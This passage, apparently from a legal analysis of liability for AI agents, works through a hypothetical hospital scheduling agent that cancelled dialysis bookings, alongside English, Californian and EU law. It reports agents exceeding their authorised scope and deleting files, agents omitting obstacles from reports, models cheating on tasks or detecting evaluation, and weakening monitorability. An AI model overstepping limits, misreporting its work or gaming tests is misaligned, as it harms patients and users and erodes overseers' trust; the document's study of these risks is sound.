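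The eye-clinic report would do the same job in the hospital case, although it doesn't prove that anybody had thought about dialysis.

Developers also publish some of their results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its safety tests. Even the contents page can help a prosecutor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on whether the model obeys restrictions and another on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's use inside the company. A developer that publishes the first kind of section can't claim it never considered that its model might disobey.

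OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception", and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Suppose a scheduling company built its agent on one of these models without any such instructions, and the agent never told a manager that it couldn't clear the backlog within its limits. The prosecution could say that the company had ignored both a published warning and a published remedy.

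A test result can also help the defence. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The 48 percent figure would make it hard to call such behaviour by the older model unforeseeable, although OpenAI measured it without the safeguards that customers get. The 0 percent figure is evidence that OpenAI learned from the incident, and it would be much stronger evidence if it came from 10,000 runs than from 100.

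### What a failure rate predicts

Suppose a developer runs its agent 40,000 times before release and the agent breaks its limits twice, or once in every 20,000 runs. If customers then run the agent five million times under similar conditions, the developer should expect about 250 failures. It couldn't have known which customers would be affected, but it could hardly claim that the failures were unforeseeable.

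A system can pass 40,000 independent tests and still fail hundreds of times in five million uses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)^40,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 40,000. At any higher rate, the developer would have had a better than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore treat 3 in 40,000 as the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, five million uses would produce about 375 failures.

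| Result of 40,000 tests | Simple estimate for five million uses | Upper limit at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 250 | About 790 |
| No failures | 0 | About 375 |

The true number of failures may be far below the upper limit. But a developer with a perfect test record still can't rule out more failures than its competitor with two test failures should expect.

The same calculation weakens the hospital developer's best evidence. In the version of the case without a warning, the agent got through 1,000 trials without a problem, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. If forty hospitals each ask the agent to clear a backlog once a week, they make 2,080 requests a year, so there could be as many as six breaches a year. The developer would have needed about 6,200 clean trials to bring the upper limit below one breach a year.

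So the trials are better evidence that the developer took care than that a breach was unforeseeable. They also don't show how serious a breach would be. Two hundred and fifty late eye tests would be a nuisance, while a single cancelled dialysis session could kill someone. The developer might add that human booking clerks make mistakes too, perhaps more often. That is a good argument that releasing the agent was reasonable, but by making it the developer concedes that mistakes were foreseeable.

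### When test rates do not carry over

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and that real use resembles them, but often neither is true. A developer that runs 400 scenarios a hundred times each has 40,000 results but has looked at only 400 situations. If none of them involves a hospital with a dialysis unit, repeating them won't show how the system behaves in one. Summer Yue's email agent behaved well on a dummy inbox but lost her instruction in her much larger real one.

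A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. In either case, misbehaviour could be more common in real use than the tests suggest.

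Tests run without the usual safeguards can also make the danger to customers look greater than it is, as OpenAI found when it repeated its own test with ChatGPT's public set-up.

Published counts of cheating may be too low. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and counted any action that went outside a task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, checked each instance of successful cheating by hand but warned that its tool could have missed others. Such figures can therefore support a prosecutor's claim that cheating happened at least as often as reported, but not a developer's claim that it happened no more often.

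### Earlier incidents

An incident proves that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, but it counts against a developer only if the developer knew or should have known about it in time to act. The PocketOS deletion is therefore evidence of what the developer could foresee during the months it hosted the system, but not of what it could foresee at release.

A prosecutor might prefer evidence of many ordinary incidents to one dramatic story, which is easier to dismiss as a freak event. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from software forums and similar sites. It classes 622 of them as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access. Most did little damage, but 121 involved severe harm.

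Nobody verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories, so a court shouldn't rely on the collection to prove that any one event happened. It also can't yield a failure rate, because there is no count of the times agents worked properly. It is much better evidence of notice, because a developer that had looked would have found hundreds of people complaining that agents had destroyed things.

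*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a more selective catalogue, includes 25 cases in which the agent both overreached and deceived someone. But no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so the catalogue concludes that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied". That conclusion would hurt the hospital developer's defence more than the incidents themselves, because its agent also left a complete log that nobody looked at.

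### Independent evaluations

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

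| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 percent each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |

"Cheating" here includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Apart from the stakes, this is very close to what happened at the hospital.

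The spread matters most to a developer that builds on somebody else's model. If it picked one that cheats in half of all runs when others cheat in a few percent, the prosecution would ask why. But the scores are averages from a small set of scenarios, and their margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average of 4 percent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one and never in the other 24. The second pattern would be far worse for a developer whose product resembled that one scenario, because the failure would be predictable. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which would help an expert tell which pattern a model follows.

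Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the scores harder to game but means a defendant's expert can't easily check them. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In any case, the tracker appeared nearly three months too late to show what the hospital developer should have known in September.

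An earlier study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), is better evidence on that point. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successful attempts involved cheating. Dreadnode then listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Its measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

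The hospital developer relied on a written prohibition, and published evidence dated 29 July showed that such prohibitions work only some of the time. The developer's lawyers would say that hacking puzzles encourage cheating in a way that outpatient bookings don't. They could also cite earlier audits that found much less cheating, including NIST's figure of 0.3 percent of logs on one hacking benchmark. But NIST's figure covers all attempts, while Dreadnode's 37.1 percent covers only successful ones, so the two can't be compared directly. A jury that heard both without an explanation would be confused.

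Evaluators have also studied whether anyone would catch a misbehaving agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

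A developer would quote that last statement to show that even the government's experts can't promise good behaviour. The prosecution would reply that nobody should therefore depend on good behaviour where patients' lives are at stake. The prosecution has the stronger argument, at least in the hospital case, because an automatic block on the dialysis list would work whether or not anyone could follow the agent's reasoning.

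Outside evaluators deserve scrutiny too. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will create meaningful oversight. Before giving weight to a favourable evaluation, a court would want to know who chose the evaluator, what access it had, and who could have stopped it from publishing a bad result. Cotra's more basic objection is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply.

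### Laws that name the risk

A developer will find it hard to claim that nobody had thought of losing control of an AI system, because two American states and the European Union have written the idea into law, though in different words.

| Text | Wording | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Critical safety incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
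| New York's RAISE Act | As signed in December 2025, safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Amendments in 2026 brought the definitions close to California's | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Loss of control means risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Published in July 2025 and voluntary. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |

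These texts are aimed at developers of the most powerful models, so a company with a modest scheduling model might fall outside all of them. California's definition of catastrophic risk also requires a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. One dialysis patient's death falls far below that threshold. But a single death is enough to count as a critical safety incident if there was a loss of control, a term SB 53 does not define.

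The word "or" in the EU's wording would help a prosecutor with that term, because losing just one of the listed abilities would be enough. Staff could have shut the hospital agent down at any moment, but a developer whose agent doesn't keep to its written limits has lost the ability to direct it reliably.

None of this sets the standard of care in an English criminal court. But the laws prove that the general danger was public knowledge before the agent's release in March 2026, since the EU's code and SB 53 both existed by then. Neither covers this agent specifically, so it is fairer to use them to explain why a developer should have checked its own product for dangers. The developer can reply that the same laws permit companies to build such models and mostly require them to assess and report the risks, which implies that legislators thought some risk acceptable.

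### A system's own predictions

An AI system may itself contain evidence of what its developer should have foreseen. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts should use it. Under their framework, which they call Operational Agency, an AI system remains property, with no rights or duties. A court would examine three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it:

- The goals that the system pursues are evidence of what its makers intended.
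- Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee.
- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

The second is the important one here. It covers risk scores, logged warnings and similar records that the system produces as it works, as well as what Mukherjee and Chang call "embedded knowledge", meaning what a model has absorbed from its training data. They compare the developer to a drug company, which can't call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it. They cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case about tugboats that had no radios to receive storm warnings. The court held that a whole trade can be careless if it is slow to adopt an available device. Mukherjee and Chang think a developer that ignores its own system's warnings is arguably worse than the tugboat owner, because it already has the means of getting warnings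 that the owner lacked.

This is persuasive for logged warnings. If the hospital agent's software had flagged the first dialysis cancellation as a possible breach, the log entry would be much like an internal memo. But it would date from Friday night, so it would support a charge about supervision, not one about the release.

The number of warnings also matters. Suppose a monitor raises an alert on 1 percent of five million uses, or 50,000 times. If there are 250 real failures, at most one alert in 200 is genuine, and an engineer who missed the one that mattered may have been overwhelmed rather than careless. The prosecution would answer that the company should have sorted the alerts by severity and put any involving dialysis at the top.

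The knowledge embedded in a model through training is much weaker evidence of what its developer could foresee. A large language model has learned from much of the internet, no doubt including many pages about missed dialysis. If the developer should have known everything in the training data, almost every harm becomes foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts would still have to decide how far to take this idea.

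In a more useful version of the exercise, an expert could take the model as it stood in March, describe the planned product to it, and ask what might go wrong, without mentioning the death. If "the agent may alter urgent treatment" came up in most of a hundred answers, the developer could have had that warning with very little effort, and the comparison with the radio would hold. If it came up once, near the bottom of a list of 200 risks, the exercise would prove very little. The question has to be neutral, because an expert who asked why the agent had cancelled dialysis would get the same sort of answer as the PocketOS agent's "confession".

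The proposal is also limited under English criminal law because it establishes only what a developer ought to have known. That is enough for an offence based on carelessness, but recklessness requires proof of what a person actually knew. To prove knowledge in corporate cases, Mukherjee and Chang rely on an American doctrine that treats the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's knowledge. English courts have traditionally refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way to establish a company's guilt.

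### Whether honest testing is punished

The case against the head of product would be far weaker without the eye-clinic report, which exists because a tester did the job properly. A cynical lawyer might therefore advise the next developer to run fewer tests or keep the results out of writing, which would make the public less safe.

The usual reply is that failing to test is itself a fault. Mukherjee and Chang quote the principle from an influential American restatement of product liability law: "A seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal." An English court would reach much the same conclusion if it asked what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. On a health and safety charge, the developer has to prove its own precautions, so having no test records would be a serious handicap. In a corporate manslaughter trial, jurors may consider whether the company's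 attitudes and practices encouraged safety failures, and a policy of not looking for problems would be a striking example.

The reply is much less convincing for individuals, because the law gives executives some reason to stay ignorant. An executive who never commissioned tests can truthfully deny knowing of the risk, which helps against a charge of recklessness. *Broughton* offers similar protection against a charge of gross negligence manslaughter.

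The prosecution may also need to prove that proper tests would have found the problem. It could run a preserved copy of the agent thousands of times to measure the failure rate. But a flaw as rare as the hospital agent's would have had a fair chance of going undetected in 1,000 trials, so the prosecution would fall well short of the criminal standard of proof.

A developer may be more tempted to test too little than not to test at all, because a short run of trials will usually miss a rare flaw and produce a clean report to show a jury. A court should therefore ask how the developer chose the number and type of trials before giving weight to the result.

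Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring developers to test their systems. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and companies that sign the EU's code commit to evaluating their models. When every competitor has to test, a company gains less by avoiding the evidence. American law generally stops claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to make repairs. Parliament could protect honest test reports in a similar way, but a blanket protection would go too far, because it would hide a report from the jury even when a manager had read it and done nothing.

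Courts can do a lot without new legislation by focusing on how a developer responded to a bad test result. The head of product erred by releasing the agent unchanged after reading the report. If the developer had added the block the tester recommended, the same report would have been its best evidence of care.

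## Apply the plea to a civil claim

Even if a jury acquitted the developer, the dead woman's family could still sue it for damages. The eye-clinic report would matter in that case too, but the family would only have to prove that the developer was more likely than not careless (the "balance of probabilities").

A developer whose plea failed in a criminal court could try a version of it in a civil claim. A conviction would count against the developer, because English civil courts presume that a convicted defendant committed the offence unless the defendant proves otherwise. But a conviction for a strict-liability offence would prove little about whether the developer had been careless. And if the criminal plea failed because the developer kept partial control of its agent, that might not matter in the civil case, because civil courts have excused people who kept partial control.

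### Drivers who fell ill at the wheel

At first, the civil courts borrowed the criminal rule. In *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), a man had a stroke before getting into his car and hit another vehicle while still impaired. According to H2O's casebook summary, *Roberts v. Ramsbottom*, he did not realise he was unfit to drive, although he admitted to "feelings of queerness". Mr Justice Neill reviewed several criminal cases on automatism and held that a driver could escape liability only if his actions were "wholly beyond his control". This driver had deliberately tried to steer, so he was liable. In the case of the lorry driver on the motorway, the criminal courts later approved this decision.

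In 1997 the Court of Appeal doubted that rule in a civil case, *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another*. Terence Tarleton was driving a lorry for Weetabix when he failed to take a bend and crashed into a shop. A tumour he did not know about had gradually starved his brain of glucose, and he had already been in two minor incidents that day. The court held that a gradual illness, like a sudden one, could excuse a driver, provided he was unaware of it.

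e-lawresources' *Mansfield v Weetabix [1997] EWCA Civ 1352 Court of Appeal* quotes Lord Justice Leggatt, who compared Tarleton with a reasonably competent driver unaware that he had, or might have, a condition that impaired his driving. Leggatt said that to ignore the condition would be "to impose strict liability. But that is not the law". According to Pullar's 2019 article on mental illness and negligence, he accepted that a criminal defendant would have to show automatism, but said that "in civil cases that is not the test".

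Low blood sugar had also impaired Perkins, the diabetic whom the High Court told magistrates to convict. The criminal court asked whether Perkins had kept any control, whereas the civil court asked whether Tarleton could have known he was ill.

Courts are much less sympathetic to a driver who knows he is ill. In *Green v Haynes* (2014), decided by Mr Justice Supperstone, a consultant named Peter Haynes left a conference in Norwich within half an hour of arriving because he felt unwell. He phoned his wife from the car park to ask her to arrange a doctor's appointment, then drove off. Minutes later he fainted on a dual carriageway, and his car veered down a slip road into a line of stationary cars, leaving Simon Green with permanent brain damage.

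Green's lawyers accepted that Haynes had passed out before the collision but argued that he should not have been driving. Haynes said he had felt only mild indigestion, but his doctor's booking system showed an urgent appointment with the note "ongoing d&v" (diarrhoea and vomiting). The judge did not believe him and held that he had been negligent to set off.

The judge also found against Haynes because of how he drove. Even if it had been reasonable to drive home, a man in his condition should have stayed in the inside lane and driven slowly enough to stop if he got worse. Haynes had been in the outside lane, probably doing nearly 70 miles an hour. He claimed that he began to faint only two or three seconds after the first severe pain. The judge thought it was longer, and that a slower driver in the inside lane would have had time to pull over or at least avoid the crash.

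### An irrational act is not an involuntary one

The Court of Appeal limited the excuse further in *Dunnage v Randall* (2015). A man named Vince, who was having a severe episode of paranoid schizophrenia, visited his nephew, poured petrol over himself and ignited a lighter. He died, and the nephew, who had tried to stop him, suffered serious burns. The nephew sued Vince's estate, which in practice meant suing Vince's household insurer.

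A criminal court might well have found Vince not guilty by reason of insanity. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (2015), the Court of Appeal thought this had no bearing on the civil claim. 12KBW's *Dunnage v (1) Randall (2) UK Insurance Limited*, a barristers' case note, explains that medical incapacity excuses a defendant only if it entirely eliminates his fault or responsibility. Vince was deranged, but his mind still directed his actions, so his estate was liable. Lady Justice Arden called liability the "price for being able to move freely within society" despite his illness.

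The insurance policy covered only accidental injury. The court held that the burns were accidental because Vince had lost the ability to make choices and so could not have intended them. In law, the same event could therefore be both an accident and a failure to take reasonable care. Similarly, a developer that proved nobody meant to harm the dialysis patient might keep its insurance cover but could still be liable.

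Pullar finds *Dunnage* inconsistent with *Mansfield*. Neither Vince nor Tarleton could have met the standard of a reasonable person, and neither seems blameworthy, yet only Tarleton, whose illness was physical, escaped liability. Pullar wants Parliament to let judges excuse some mentally ill defendants. This is a strong argument about Vince, but it would not help a company whose employees were well enough to have chosen differently.

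### What a developer could take from the driving cases

In a criminal court, the developer's greatest difficulty is that it could have switched the agent off at any time. *Mansfield* removes that difficulty in a civil court, where the developer's lawyers could argue that the agent had a hidden flaw, like Tarleton's tumour, that the developer had no reason to know about.

The comparison has two problems. Nobody expects a lorry driver to have a brain scan before every delivery, but a developer can run thousands of trials before releasing a product. Tarleton's illness also affected his ability to notice the symptoms, whereas the flaw in the agent did not stop an engineer from reading its log.

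Without the illness, *Mansfield* reduces to the ordinary question of whether the defendant knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. The developer would just be denying that it was careless, as any defendant in a negligence claim can.

If a tester had warned the company about the eye clinic, the developer would look much more like Haynes. The judge's second ground would be especially damaging, because even if releasing the agent after the warning was reasonable, the developer should have released it in a way that allowed someone to stop it in time, such as with an automatic block or an alert. The developer had nearly five hours between the first cancellation and the one that led to the woman's death, whereas Haynes lost an argument about a few seconds.

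If all 1,000 trials had gone smoothly, the developer would look more like Tarleton, but only until the first dialysis cancellation on Friday evening. Tarleton did not understand what his two earlier incidents meant, so the court did not hold them against him. The developer's staff would have understood the first cancellation at once if any of them had looked at it.

The burden of proof is also heavier for the defendant in a civil case than in a prosecution, where the Crown would have to disprove automatism. The Law Society of Scotland's *Stormy seas for the defence of automatism*, which draws on English cases, explains that a civil defendant has to prove it. Kopelman adds that defendants must show they could not have anticipated the loss of consciousness early enough to avoid the accident. Courts are reluctant to accept the defence because it leaves a blameless victim without compensation.

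### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026 is the fullest attempt so far to apply English civil law to AI, and it covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce says six lawyers drafted it in consultation with a wider group of experts. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the judges in *Dunnage*, chairs the Taskforce. The statement does not bind any court, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

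The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, this means that the more a system can do on its own, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. Much would depend on the system's capabilities and on how closely someone supervised it, or should have.

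The phrase "acts of the kind" favours the family because it directs the court towards a fairly general description, such as unauthorised changes to bookings. The developer could not escape liability by showing that nobody had predicted cancelled dialysis.

Freshfields reports this conclusion as part of the Taskforce's discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the agent's own choice breaks the link between a developer's conduct and the harm. The conclusion therefore doesn't amount to strict liability with one exception, though it sounds that way on its own. The family would still have to show that the developer owed the woman a duty of care and breached it. If nobody was at fault, and neither a contract nor product liability law applied, the Taskforce's view is that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which in this case would be on the family.

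The developer probably owed a duty of care because it built its agent for hospitals. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the Taskforce distinguishes companies that make a narrow application from those that make general-purpose models, which are less likely to owe a duty for uses they could not foresee. If the scheduling company had built its agent on another company's model, the family would do better to sue the scheduling company than the model's maker.

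The Taskforce uses the example of software that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The hospital developer could reply that thirty missing dialysis appointments were easy to detect, and that it could reasonably expect hospital staff to notice them. That is a fair point about the hospital's responsibility, but the developer's own staff could have noticed the missing appointments just as easily.

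A developer is also more likely to have taken on a duty if it issues updates to address risks. A&O Shearman says this could discourage companies from fixing their software, but expects the danger to be small because withholding a fix makes an injury more likely and may breach a duty the company turns out to owe anyway.

The breach would be harder to prove. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. That would help the developer with the clean trials. The Taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at the highest levels of autonomy unless the law develops further, which is hard to reconcile with "highly likely". Greater autonomy gives a developer more reason to supervise its system, but it can also make particular acts harder to foresee. In the hospital case the reason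 to supervise matters more, because the agent's log was available all weekend.

Missing records would hurt the developer more in a civil claim than in a prosecution. If a defendant's breach of duty has made something difficult to prove, a civil court can judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere says the Taskforce would apply this approach to a developer that ought to have recorded certain inputs but did not. Experts could also fill gaps by experiment, for example by running the agent with and without a block on the dialysis list.

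### Why the family might sue the hospital instead

The family may not need to sue the developer, because an English hospital has a duty to its patients that it cannot pass on to a supplier. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust uses an outside company's diagnostic tool and is liable for a fault in it, even though it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust can then ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

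The developer's argument about control would then arise in a dispute between two organisations with a contract. The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes of this kind. If the developer promised that its agent would change only the bookings a hospital assigned to it, the agent's conduct put the developer in breach. The developer could not defend itself by showing that its staff had not wanted the agent to do this. It would have to rely on whatever limits on liability it had negotiated.

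The developer might also blame the patient for waiting at home. The Taskforce says a court can reduce damages if the injured person was partly at fault, though never to zero. But the text message told her the hospital would contact her, so a court would be unlikely to blame her for waiting.

### California bars the argument by statute

California has dealt with the automatism-style plea more directly than any English court. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, enacted by AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

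The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which this defence had worked, according to its *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars.

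In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the defence would succeed in California even without the bill. It thought the bill might matter in future cases where an AI tool did something that nobody wanted and that nobody could trace to a human design choice. It reasoned that AI systems are tools and that some person or company must answer for the harm they do. Andrew Ferguson took a similar position in September 2026 when he objected to anthropomorphising AI agents. His agency, the FTC, enforces consumer protection law mainly through civil cases, so his remarks are more relevant to a civil claim than to a prosecution, but they do not bind courts.

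Business groups opposed the bill. TechNet, which represents technology companies, said it risked creating strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation or foreseeability. The Senate committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. The final statute largely addresses the objection about evidence, because it expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

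Suppose the hospital were in Los Angeles. The developer's possible arguments would fare differently under the statute.

| Developer's argument | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent did this by itself, so the company is not responsible | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would change bookings outside its assignment | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The hospital gave the agent's account access to every booking | Yes, as evidence about another party's fault |
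| The agent's decision was a new cause that broke the link with anything the company did | Unclear |

The last argument is difficult because it concerns causation, which the statute allows the developer to dispute, but relies on the agent's autonomy, which the statute bars as a defence. On a sensible reading, the developer could argue that the event was unforeseeable, but not that the agent's autonomy alone broke the chain of causation. Otherwise a lawyer could avoid the ban by presenting the same defence as an argument about causation.

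The statute also covers the hospital, because the hospital used the agent. The two organisations could still blame each other, but not the agent. The statute applies only to civil claims, so it would not stop a developer from making an automatism-style plea in a Californian prosecution.

*Benavides v Tesla* shows how an American jury can divide the blame. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot system switched on killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo in Florida while the driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla has contested the verdict. The plaintiffs based their claim on Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so they did not have to show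 that the car's driving was legally Tesla's own act.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) leaves even less room for the plea, because it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's introduction treats AI developers as manufacturers.

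A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that the claimant suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can presume a defect if, for example, the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. Patients are surely entitled to expect that an outpatient scheduling agent will leave dialysis sessions alone.

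The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to go on learning after release affects its safety. According to an introductory passage, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive thus treats the unpredictability on which an automatism-style plea relies as the manufacturer's own design choice. A claimant in the hospital case may not need this provision, because the agent probably acquired its flaw in training and was therefore already defective when released.

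The development risk defence is the closest equivalent to the plea. A producer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test concerns the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own staff's ignorance.

The developer whose 1,000 trials all went smoothly would very probably have found the defect by running about 3,000, which required no new science. An English court could decide that 1,000 trials were enough for a reasonable company, but the development risk defence would still fail because a longer test could have found the defect.

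A developer might answer that no test could have identified *which* request would go wrong. The High Court in London rejected a similar argument under the EU's earlier directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but could not tell which bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence did not cover a known risk just because nobody could identify the affected bags. Developers know that agents sometimes exceed their limits, so they would face the same difficulty.

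The defence is weaker still if the developer hosts the agent itself. *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a summary chart, notes that the relevant knowledge includes what was available while the product remained within the manufacturer's control. Hosting keeps the agent within the developer's control, so the developer could not rely on what experts knew at release if they had since learned how to find the defect. A manufacturer can also remain liable for a defect that appears after release if an update, or the lack of one, caused it.

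The directive leaves some choices to national governments, including whether to remove the development risk defence for particular kinds of product. A private claimant generally cannot enforce the directive against a company until the national government has passed laws to implement it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary adopted its legislation in December 2025, but in the summer of 2026 Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

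None of this would help the family of a patient in England. The UK's own strict liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product, such as a car. The Law Commission is reviewing how the Act should treat software. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new directive by the same deadline as EU countries, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If the developer released a new version of its agent in January 2027, patients in Belfast could therefore have stronger rights against it than patients in Birmingham.

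### The hospital case under each set of rules

Suppose the same events happened in England, in Los Angeles and in an EU country that had put the directive into law. In the EU case, the agent has to be released after 9 December 2026, because the older rules would cover a release in March.

| Law | What is left of the plea | If the developer had the eye-clinic warning | If all 1,000 trials were clean |
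|---|---|---|---|
| English negligence | The developer can argue that it had no reason to know of the flaw | Probably liable | Uncertain for the release, but probably liable for leaving the agent unwatched |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | The question does not arise | The Act probably does not cover hosted software | The same |
| Californian negligence | The developer can argue that the event was unforeseeable, but not that the agent acted autonomously | Probably liable, with the hospital sharing the blame | Uncertain for the release, but the family could also rely on the lack of supervision |
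| EU directive | Only the development risk defence | Probably liable | Probably liable |

The eye-clinic report, so important in the criminal case, makes little difference under the directive. A developer would therefore have less reason to avoid testing, because ignorance would not protect it and a test might find the defect before anyone got hurt. But a careful company may have to pay as much as a careless one. That seems easier to justify for compensation than for punishment, since the developer can buy insurance and include the premium in the agent's price.

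The results would also differ if the off switch had failed on Friday evening, locking the engineer out until Monday. In an English negligence claim, the developer could argue that leaving the agent running was no longer careless from 21:20, but it would still have to explain why nobody telephoned the hospital. A Californian court could hear the same evidence if the developer used it to show what its staff could have done, and not to blame the agent. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer's inability to switch off its hosted product would be a second defect.

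## Consider the defences a developer could use instead

The hospital developer has better defences in a criminal court than automatism, and most of them are old. A court can acquit a company if its staff meant no harm, if an outsider hijacked its product, or sometimes if it took every reasonable precaution. For these defences, the court doesn't have to decide whether software is like a part of the developer's body.

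### Denying the fault element

Most serious offences require the prosecution to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness. A developer that denies this fault element only has to leave the jury in doubt about what people at the company knew or intended.

The Law Commission's example of an AI system that sends false statements to investors, with no employee checking them, illustrates how far this defence can go. The charge would fall under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. Broadly, the prosecution would have to prove three things:

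1. The company made a false statement.
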